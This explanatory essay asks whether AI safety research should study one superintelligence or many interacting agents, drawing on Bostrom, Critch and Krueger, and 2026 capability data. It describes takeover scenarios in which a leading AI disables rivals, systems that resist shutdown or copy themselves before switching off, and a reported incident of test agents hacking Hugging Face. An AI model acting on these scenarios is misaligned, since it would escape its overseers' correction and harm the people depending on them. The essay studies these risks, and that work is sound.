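# One Superintelligence or Many Interacting Systems: What Should AI Safety Research Study?

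## What does it mean to study one superintelligence or many interacting systems?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system that pursues something its makers did not want. Most of this work has studied a single AI system. Researchers train one model, test it, and ask what would happen if it became far more capable than people. A smaller body of work studies groups in which many AI systems trade, negotiate, divide up tasks or compete, with people and institutions among them. Some researchers do both, but the two approaches lead to different experiments and different ideas of what a solution would look like.

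AI research has focused more on single systems than on interacting ones. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers developed most standard safety methods with one powerful system in mind. The standard methods include training a model on human ratings of its answers and reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) find the same focus across the industry. Benchmarks rank single models, and forecasters predict the arrival of "the" first AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do).

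### The terms

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A coding agent may read a bug report, edit three files, run the tests, see one fail and try again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The boundary is blurry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws no sharp line but tends to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

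A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that interact and adapt to one another. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. The first takes the request and assigns the work. The second searches for market news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and the fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. These agents share a goal, but agents in a multi-agent system don't have to. The trading programs of two rival banks also form a multi-agent system, though nobody designed it as one.

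*Superintelligence* means an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that outperformed the best chemists, executives and lawyers at their own work would come close. So would a million agents that could do this only by working together. Safety research may not need such a high threshold. Critch and Krueger (2020) do not start from superintelligence in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, because an AI technology could become unstoppable without reaching it. They compare this to a virus, which can destroy its host by getting past the immune system, without being more intelligent than the host.

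Technical researchers mostly use *alignment* in the narrow sense of getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch notes that this can mean either trying to do it or succeeding. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is aligned in the first sense but not the second. The definition covers one system and one party giving instructions. Critch and Krueger point out that it becomes ambiguous with several systems, because an aligned group might be one in which each system serves its own user or one whose combined effect is what people want. Ten negotiating agents that each serve a different client could fit the first description and still leave all ten clients worse off.

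Bostrom coined the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, so the word does not mean "one AI system". Bostrom also states that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

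A future is *unipolar* if one dominant AI system or actor shapes it, and *multipolar* if several do, each constraining the others. It would be unipolar, for example, if one laboratory's system became so advanced that it could stop every rival from catching up. It would be multipolar if four or five developers in different countries remained about equally advanced and each could resist the rest.

All of this assumes that we can count AI systems, which is harder than counting people because developers can copy software at will and a large model may run across many chips. Critch and Krueger propose a rough test called operational separation. A unit counts as a separate system if it has a high-bandwidth connection among its own sensors, processors and actuators, and only low-bandwidth connections to other units. By this test, a model running on a rack of tightly linked chips is one system, while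 a thousand copies of it, each working on its own machine and exchanging short messages, are a thousand systems, even though they learned the same things in training. Critch and Krueger resist treating the thousand copies as a single agent because doing so hides the real difficulties, which are dividing up responsibilities and balancing the freedom of each unit against the functioning of the whole.

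### A forecast, a modelling choice and a priority

Arguments about "one or many" often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

How many powerful systems there will be is a forecasting question, and the evidence would include the cost of building them, how fast competitors copy each other and how long a leader could keep its lead. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this approach in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They try to estimate the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. They treat whether that outcome would be good for humanity as a separate question. They tentatively think a multipolar world would be safer, but add that readers who disagree can keep the models and reverse the recommendations.

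Whether researchers should analyse one agent or many depends on the problem. Economists treat a firm as one actor when they study prices and as many employees when they study pay. Similarly, a researcher needs only one agent to study why it misreports its test results, but at least two to study how pricing agents drift toward the same high price. Hammond and colleagues apply a similar test in their survey, excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. They therefore exclude alignment itself, though they acknowledge its importance.

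Deciding which work is most valuable now involves questions that neither a forecast nor a model settles, such as how much progress one more person could make, how many people already work on the problem, and whether some results have to come before others. Critch's ratings of ten existing research areas show that an area's priority can differ greatly from what the number of users or systems it involves would suggest. Critch argues that work on one user and one system is inadequate for humanity's survival, and wants more attention on problems with many parties. Yet multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by trial and error, gets 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, while interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, gets 8. The low score rests on Critch's guess that companies will apply the results mostly to deploying fleets of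 fast-interacting machines. Critch admits the scores are "entirely subjective", but they don't contradict the call for more attention to problems with many parties.

One person can give different answers to the three questions. Suppose a researcher makes a multipolar forecast, expecting the world of 2035 to contain millions of agents from a handful of competing developers, none of them dominant. The same researcher may work for a year on whether a single model hides its mistakes from its user. If most of those millions of agents turn out to be copies of a few models, a large part of the population will share any flaw in one model. Anyone who later studies the population will also want to know how its members behave. Conversely, someone who expects a singleton may study groups, either because the singleton could contain many agents or because many rivals may be active before it forms.

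Keeping the questions separate also helps when reading arguments for "many". Singer and Garzino Demo argue that intellectually diverse teams of agents will make more scientific breakthroughs than one superintelligent model, although their paper's title sounds like a position on what safety researchers should study. If they are right, developers have a reason to build teams, which is relevant to forecasting what kind of systems will exist. But a safety researcher could not infer from this which unit to analyse, much less which project to fund.

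### Critch and Krueger's grid

The number of people giving instructions matters as well as the number of AI systems. Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more AI systems. Each side can be one or many, which gives four cases. The name of each case puts the human side first, so "single/multi" means one human stakeholder and several AI systems. A stakeholder can be a person, or an institution united enough for an AI system to treat it as a single stakeholder.

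| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: getting a system to accept correction | Single/multi: shutting down a whole group safely |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: sharing control of a system among a committee | Multi/multi: getting systems with different owners to respect a common social order |

Corrigibility is a typical single/single problem. A system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. A system may resist being switched off because it could then no longer pursue its goal. One proposed remedy is to make the system uncertain about its reward, the score it tries to maximise. When a person reaches for the off switch, the system can then take this as evidence that continuing would score badly, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. Critch and Krueger report that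 this remedy can fail if the designers specify the uncertainty wrongly, and that too much uncertainty makes the system worse at its job.

If the same owner has a hundred agents, each with a working off switch, shutdown becomes a new problem, because a step that is safe for one agent may not be safe for all of them together. A hospital can cope with one doctor being out sick, but not with every doctor being out on the same day. Shutting down only some of the agents has its own dangers. Critch and Krueger give the example of a pilot taking off, which is normal unless all the air traffic controllers have stopped work. An agent might also copy its code to another system before it shuts down, which would make it unclear what "off" means. For controlling groups of agents, they list only problems and leave future researchers to find research directions.

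The multi/single problem in the table arises when, for example, several governments jointly own one powerful system. They could build it to run only after each government enters a password, or physically divide its components among themselves. They would also have to decide whether stopping it requires everyone's consent or only one member's. Letting any one member stop the system protects against reckless partners, but it also gives a malicious member a powerful threat, and if members stop the system too often, it is no longer worth sharing. Critch and Krueger want good methods for sharing control partly because rivals who can share one system have less reason to race to build their own.

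One research direction Critch and Krueger propose for multi/multi is social contract learning, which means enabling AI systems to respect the largely unwritten terms on which people in a society deal with each other. When two self-driving cars meet at a junction, there are four parties involved, the two cars and their two passengers. Each car has to serve its own passenger well enough to keep the customer, while also respecting the other car. With many cars on the road, manufacturers must also worry about traffic jams. A related direction is what they call human-compatible equilibria, stable patterns of interaction that do not destroy or replace the people in them. They illustrate the opposite with a business owner who writes a blog. To keep up in the search rankings, she hands an outside firm the layout, then the headlines, and finally the posts themselves, and so replaces herself as the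 writer.

The choice between studying one superintelligence and studying many systems is a choice between columns of the grid. Committee control belongs to single-system research, even though it involves many people, because the unit of analysis is still one AI system. Practice has moved fastest in the single/multi cell, where one person works with a team of agents. None of the ten areas that Critch rated fell into this cell, but the arrangement is now ordinary, and the financial report described above is an example. Hammond and colleagues think it may be the most likely way for agents with a common goal to arise in practice.

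Critch and Krueger also expect the world to move between the cells. Their *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to a single powerful system, other people will have incentives to seek a share of the control, and its creators or other institutions to replicate it. A single/single breakthrough then turns into a multi/multi situation, whether or not anyone has studied one. For this reason they separate the benefits of research from those of deployment. Research on one system helps researchers understand several, but a product based on it may spread widely before anyone knows how the copies interact. Critch and Krueger favour preparing early as a value judgement, not because they predict that this must end badly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and future institutions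 might coordinate on AI just as well.

### Chronology

The main works in this debate appeared between 2014 and 2025. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard reference for the single-system picture. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler published a long report on "comprehensive AI services", which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each limited to a bounded task. Critch and Krueger released their research agenda in June 2020. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays on research strategy. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published the survey by Hammond and 43 co-authors from universities, companies and research institutes. In December 2025 Tomašev and four colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, published their paper on "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that first appears in a network of narrower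 agents.

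## Why did early safety research start from a single superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Researchers then had no system on which to test ideas about superintelligence, so early safety research consisted mostly of arguments about what a superintelligence would do. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as prominent researchers of this period, and both wrote mainly about a single dominant system. Four arguments support that choice, and each can be judged separately. Someone who thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely can still accept the last two.

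### The first system decides the outcome

The argument from a decisive lead begins with the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 and that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The idea is that once machines are smart enough to make themselves smarter, each improvement helps them find the next, and they quickly leave human intelligence far behind. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that if there is a threshold beyond which a system can keep improving itself, the future may depend mainly on the makeup of whichever mind crosses it first. This *first-mover effect* assumes that a hostile first system could wipe out humanity, and that a friendly one could stop hostile systems from appearing later or from doing harm. If both assumptions are true,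 safety researchers have little reason to think about any system after the first.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how large the lead would have to be. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has started. In a slower takeoff, projects could overlap, but a lead of six months could still be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the crossover point, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the leader finishes in month 12, and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. A six-month gap would not be unusual. For six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite, Bostrom puts the lag between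 the leader and the next country at between one month and five years.

The leader also has to stay ahead while others try to copy it. Bostrom accepts that copying helps those behind, but suggests that a follower can fall so far back that it can no longer use the leader's advances. An AI system might also guard its secrets better than a company, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could then disable the competing projects, but might not do so. Bostrom gives the example of the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate everyone else, yet formed no singleton.

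If a singleton forms, what happens next depends almost entirely on its values. A hostile superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so Bostrom thinks humanity probably gets only one chance.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the argument for years. In a debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street, he opposed the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, and adds that contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, himself treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence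 as an open question. A footnote extends the word "agency" to well-coordinated groups, so the single winner that the argument needs could be a team.

### Several superintelligences might turn into one

In chapter 11 of the book, Bostrom considers what would happen if nobody gained a decisive lead and several superintelligent systems of about equal strength emerged. He does so partly because one might hope that rival systems would keep each other in check, and partly because this could happen without anyone planning it. He argues that such a world might be bad for people and that it might not last.

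The first strand draws on Hanson's economics. If software workers are cheap to copy and better than people at nearly every job, wages fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors took over their work. Unlike horses, people own capital. Capital has long earned about 30% of the world's income. In this scenario it would earn nearly all of a vastly larger income, so even a modest pension could become a fortune. But a population of digital minds could double in minutes. If every new mind were entitled to a share of the common wealth, the population would grow until each mind received only enough to survive. Bostrom also worries that competition would favour workers who do nothing but work, and that the most successful ones might not be conscious.

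Bostrom describes three ways a multipolar world could end in a singleton. One is a second technological leap. Two projects might reach superintelligence a few days apart, too close for either to dominate. Their machines may then do research thousands or millions of times faster than people, so the next major breakthrough could take hours, and a lead of a few days would be enough to exploit it. Attacking a rival might also be less dangerous than it is for human states, because an aggressor that lost nine-tenths of its digital population in a counterattack could restore the dead from backups. Bostrom notes that the leader gains nothing from the faster pace if spying and copying speed up as much as research does.

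A singleton could also emerge from one organisation that keeps growing. Bureaucracy, office politics and self-interest limit the size of human firms and states. Bostrom borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's idea of a *superorganism*, a group of digital minds so committed to a common goal that they would delete themselves when no longer useful. Such a group would need little supervision, and a state could staff its army and police with billions of copies of one loyal official. A group copied from one template would have a narrower range of talents than its rivals, though different copies could train for different jobs. Bostrom concedes that the same technologies might instead break large organisations apart.

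The third route to a singleton is agreement. Several superintelligent powers would gain a great deal from avoiding wars and arms races, but each would fear that the others might cheat. They could create an agency strong enough to enforce a treaty against any of them, and that agency would itself be a singleton. Bostrom thinks such an agreement might come almost immediately, since advanced machines could make a treaty easier to monitor and enforce. If negotiations fail, one coalition may win a war and form a singleton, or the fighting may never end, in which case no singleton forms.

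Bostrom gives no probabilities for these routes, and they support single-system research less than they may seem to. The quality of a treaty would depend on how the rival systems bargained beforehand, which is a multi-agent question. The singleton might also take a long time to form. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online chart of the book's argument, defends the book's focus by suggesting that multipolar scenarios may resolve into unipolar ones within "decades or centuries", but people would have to live in a multipolar world until then.

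Bostrom did not think the end of a multipolar world would necessarily be bad. His 2005 essay on singletons lists problems that a singleton could solve, including arms races and a race to colonise space that would use up resources belonging to everyone. This makes the eventual singleton's values more important, which again directs attention to a single decision-maker.

### A safe group needs safe members

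Bostrom ends Chapter 11 by returning to the question of how to keep one superintelligence safe because, he argues, even in a stable multipolar world "the original principal–agent problem remains unsolved". A principal–agent problem arises when someone delegates a task and cannot be sure that the delegate will act in their interest. With ten competing superintelligences, people would have this problem with each one, in addition to any trouble the ten cause among themselves.

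In the chapter's economic example, machines may earn higher returns on capital than people do because they invest more skilfully. If people know how to build a machine that faithfully manages their savings, they can earn those returns too. If they don't, the share of the economy that machines own will approach 100% even if property rights hold, though the human share could still grow in absolute terms. The treaty has the same requirement, because the parties can safely hand power to an enforcement agency only if they know how to give it the goals they agreed on. Yudkowsky similarly argued that humanity could choose its AI allies if human institutions could tell friendly systems from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people could take back, but that somebody would first have to know how to build a friendly AI.

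This argument also applies in a multipolar world, but the solution has to meet a higher standard there. A safe system can be slow or expensive if it has no rivals. If it competes with systems whose makers skipped the safeguards, it also has to keep up with them, or people will stop using it.

Controlling each AI system may be necessary for safety but not sufficient, as Bostrom's discussion of bargaining shows. Suppose two states each have a perfectly loyal AI negotiator. Advanced systems may be able to bind themselves irrevocably and prove that they have done so. The negotiator that moves first could commit to refusing any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains, leaving the other side to choose between 1% and nothing. If both have committed to demanding more than their fair share, no deal is possible, and Bostrom mentions total war as a possible result. Solving the control problem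 for each system separately would not prevent such a war, because both negotiators are already under their states' control.

Perhaps not every AI system in a population needs to be safe. Human societies mostly cope with their many criminals because the law-abiding majority can contain them. A population of AI systems might do the same, unless attack turns out to be much easier than defence. Someone would still have to know how to make most of the systems trustworthy, so safety research would still need to study single systems.

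### The hardest opponent and the easiest to analyse

Researchers can also learn from studying a single superintelligence, whatever future they expect. A method that restrained one system with enormous abilities and one fixed goal seems likely to restrain weaker and less single-minded systems too. Cryptographers reason similarly when they assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key.

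The case of a single superintelligence is also relatively simple. Bostrom lists only three sources of information for predicting what a singleton would do: facts it cannot change, such as the laws of physics; the intermediate aims that almost any goal would give it, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources; and whatever one can learn or guess about its final goals. With several superintelligences, a researcher must also study their interactions, which requires game theory, economics and the theory of evolution, although Bostrom presents these interactions as extra constraints that can help with prediction.

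Yudkowsky's work, according to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, marked a shift toward stating the field's hopes in the mathematics of decision theory. The usual idealisation there is an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function *U* assigns every possible world *w* a number for how good it is. The agent then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*),

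where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability, in the agent's judgement, that world *w* will come about if it takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. No real system could do the whole calculation. Bostrom treats it as an ideal that a system may approach as it grows more intelligent.

Even so, a researcher can use the formula to find problems on paper by imagining a single agent. Suppose a programmer wants *U* to measure happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it as "enjoying one's potential" only adds more words to define. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Bostrom thinks we can't write out a complete goal this way for any plausible human value, so he looks at ways for a system to learn values instead.

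Hendrycks and Woodside object in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that this style of research treats AI as a mathematical object, when in practice AI behaves like a complex system, with many interacting parts and behaviour that is hard to derive from the parts alone. Hendrycks makes the same case in a later textbook. The *Conclusion* of its chapter on complex systems describes AI safety as a "wicked problem". Unlike a mathematical puzzle, which stays solved, such a problem needs continuing effort and strategies that change with circumstances.

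The arrival of large language models gave this objection some support. Hardly anyone had predicted them, and much of the earlier theory did not obviously apply to them. Developers found the safety methods they now use largely by experimenting on weaker models. The idealised optimiser is also not the worst case in every respect. A lone optimiser, however powerful, will never get into a stand-off like that of the two negotiators, because it has nobody to bargain with.

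But if the first serious mistake with a superintelligence is final, as Bostrom feared, researchers can't rely on trial and error and need something closer to a solution in advance. The disagreement about mathematics is therefore largely about how many attempts humanity will get. Lessons from complex systems may also transfer badly, because people drew many of them from organisations and machines that humans built for humans, and a superintelligence would be more capable than anyone trying to manage it.

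### What the assumption did to the field

Singer and Garzino Demo attribute the industry's focus on single models partly to scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. These laws showed developers how to make a single model better, and leaderboards gave them a reason to do it, because a top score brings press coverage, investment and new customers. The two also write that most alignment research studies how to make one superintelligent system pursue goals compatible with human ones.

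They cite about ten varied surveys and papers for this, but do not count how common the framing is. One is the 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on training systems from human preferences, which was tested on video games and simulated robots. Those researchers could study one system at a time without believing anything about a future singleton. Not everyone in the field expected a singleton, either. In early 2015, the organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's book cautioned in *Superintelligence 17* that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably did not reflect a broader consensus, and named Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view.

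A more serious criticism is that the assumption encourages a dangerous strategy. If the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, a developer gains nothing by finishing second, even if it has better safety methods. A developer that considers itself careful therefore has a reason to race, and to sacrifice as much safety as it must to stay ahead. Critics see this plan in the stated strategies of the leading Western AI companies, which hope that the alignment research they do during the race will be enough when it ends. In a multipolar world, a developer that finished a few months late would lose some customers but could learn from the leader's mistakes.

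The reasoning is plausible, but it does not show that belief in a singleton caused the race, because companies would compete for revenue anyway. Bostrom drew a different lesson from the same assumption, and devoted part of a later chapter to the perils of racing and the benefits of collaboration. Rejecting the goal of a singleton also does not remove the incentive to race. Someone who fears any singleton, friendly or not, may want the runners-up to go faster, because a smaller gap makes a decisive lead less likely.

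The complaint about neglect came up again in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics accused OpenAI of failing to monitor for known dangers of agents working together, even after it had noticed such behaviour and shut it down once. They also complained that safety researchers discussed the incident mainly as a warning about a single model seizing power. The evidence for a bias across the whole field is slight, consisting of three analyses of one incident and the impression that multi-agent research rarely reaches the front pages of the two main AI safety forums. One of the three analyses was about swarms, which are many agents that work in parallel and can affect each other.

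## Will there be one dominant system or several?

The case for studying a single superintelligence rests partly on a forecast that one project will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to dominate all rivals. No company is visibly near that point in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have public models of nearly equal ability, and models that anyone can download are less than a year behind. Whether the competition stays this close depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence on that is mixed.

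The answer also depends on what one counts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, compared five leading models in October. Two came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. The relevant number for polarity is the three companies, because a company that controls its models can redirect or switch off all of them. Each model also runs as many copies at once. A world with one dominant company and ten million copies of its model would be unipolar if the copies all served that company, though they might not behave as one agent.

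### What makes a lead grow or shrink

A lead grows if being ahead helps a project improve faster than its rivals, as in the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. Let *C* be a project's capability in arbitrary units, and suppose that it grows as

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*a*.

The exponent *a* stands for the returns to AI-driven research. If *a* = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. If *a* = 2, it improves four times as fast. If *a* = 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the remaining problems get harder almost as quickly as the system gets better. Suppose one project starts with a capability of 1.1 and another with 1.0.

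| Returns | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| *a* = 1 | 2 (or any other) | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 |

In all three cases, the follower moves along the same path as the leader, reaching each level of capability after a constant delay of between 0.09 and 0.10 time units. The exponent changes how far the leader can get during that delay, so a lead of a few months could matter very little or be almost decisive.

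For *a* = 2 the exact solution is *C*(*t*) = 1/(1/*C*₀ − *t*), where *C*₀ is the starting value. The leader's capability would then become infinite at about *t* = 0.91, which is impossible. A shortage of chips, electricity or time to run experiments would slow a real project before that point. The value of *a* could also fall during takeoff as the easier improvements run out.

Spillover changes the *a* = 2 case a great deal. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a product on the market shows competitors what is possible. Suppose the follower does research as if its capability were a blend of its own (*F*) and the leader's (*L*), so that

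d*F*/d*t* = ((1 − *s*)*F* + *sL*)²,

where *s* is the strength of the spillover. If *s* is a quarter, the ratio at *t* = 0.9 is 1.9 instead of 11, and it can never exceed 9. If *s* is a half, the lead shrinks slightly, to 1.09. But the formula assumes that methods leak at once. The leader's capability rises twelvefold between *t* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, so if its methods took 0.1 time units to get out, the follower would be copying a system that the leader had long since left behind. Spillover holds projects together best when takeoff is slow, and a leader who expects a fast one has a reason to stop publishing.

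Extra computing power can make up for a late start. With *a* = 2 and no spillover, a follower whose chips let it progress 10% faster at every level of capability stays behind by the original ratio of 1.1. One that progresses 20% faster overtakes the leader at about *t* = 0.45. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. This gap makes it harder for a Chinese project to catch up, but it doesn't determine which American company would lead, because several of them share most of the 72%.

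Theft closes the gap more abruptly, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, gets the whole system at once. The thief is then behind only by the age of the stolen copy, but still needs enough chips to run it at scale. Imitators who train their own model on a rival's answers get less, since the answers show more about what the system can do than about how it was built.

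A government could make a single leader more likely by merging its country's laboratories into one national project or cutting rival countries off from chips, and less likely by making the leader wait or share its methods. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the signatories argued that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

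### How close the leaders are

The five models that Mantell and Stewart compared in October scored within three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had 169, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and by 17 November OpenAI had roughly tied it with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these as the two models that top the index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which uses a different index, also ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

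It is safer to compare these scores by converting points into time, because none of them is the *C* of the growth model, and a score of 174 does not mean 3% more capability than 169. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026, which it equated with a lag of four months. At that rate, the October spread between the three companies was about six weeks. At the longer-run trend of roughly 15 points a year, it was two to three months.

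The order also changes quickly. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quoted Google staff who blamed burnout on feeling one step behind competitors. A DeepMind employee said Google had neglected coding agents while it defended its search business from ChatGPT. At the end of September, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. I would not expect such a recovery if returns were already steep enough to lock in a leader, though Google has more chips than most companies that fall behind will have.

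Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by its third day. The indexes would still show a tie if one company's internal models were a year ahead of its products and its rivals' internal models were not.

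Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how far behind a much wider group of developers is. The answer depends on the test:

| Source | What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
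| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public data | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private data | 8–10 months |

The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two rows, from *How far behind are open models?*, suggest that public benchmarks overstate how good open models are, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The trend is also unclear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between top models is shrinking and that the gap between the United States and China has almost closed. But the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. Still, every estimate is in months, so something would have to change for a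 developer to keep a lead of several years.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A rise in the returns to AI-driven research could make one system dominant. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the laboratory. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

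The two accounts may be compatible. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited AI with helping to design, tune and debug new models, but did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Even if AI does half of a research project instantly, the project goes only twice as fast if people need as long as before for the other half. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the October report came at the start of that run. But a company can release models more often without learning faster, and its chief has a commercial reason to emphasise rapid progress. Neither account gives a value for *a*, which would require knowing whether each improvement in the AI brings a larger improvement next time.

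Measurements of progress give slightly more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, the shape that the growth model produces when *a* is 2. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause seems to have been the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can raise the rate of progress once without any feedback loop, and it is hard to distinguish the two from a curve fitted to the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention this in connection with AI's contributions to research, but note that it is a single data point.

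Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already use. Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers take a position between these in *From AGI to ASI*. According to *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, they consider an explosive takeoff unlikely but write that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

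In the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by the user casens, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first "weakly general" AI, which has to meet a fairly low standard, and the first superintelligent one. In July 2026 the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months. In November 2024 the median was 42.2 months, and forecasters gave a 2.1% chance that the gap would be less than about a day. The July 2026 forecasters also expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first general AI, by a stricter standard, in November 2030.

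A takeoff of 28 months would be long compared with the current gap between the leading companies, so several projects would probably go through it together and have time to copy each other. This is less clear if takeoff lasts eight months, the short end of the forecast, because open models trail by about that long on private tests. The number of projects that take part also does not determine how many survive.

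### When a lead becomes dominance

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this last step. They assume AGIs that seek power and can improve themselves. The first such system would have a motive to disable any other that might later stop it, and later systems would have a motive to prepare a defence. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers an actor who has not yet mounted a defence.

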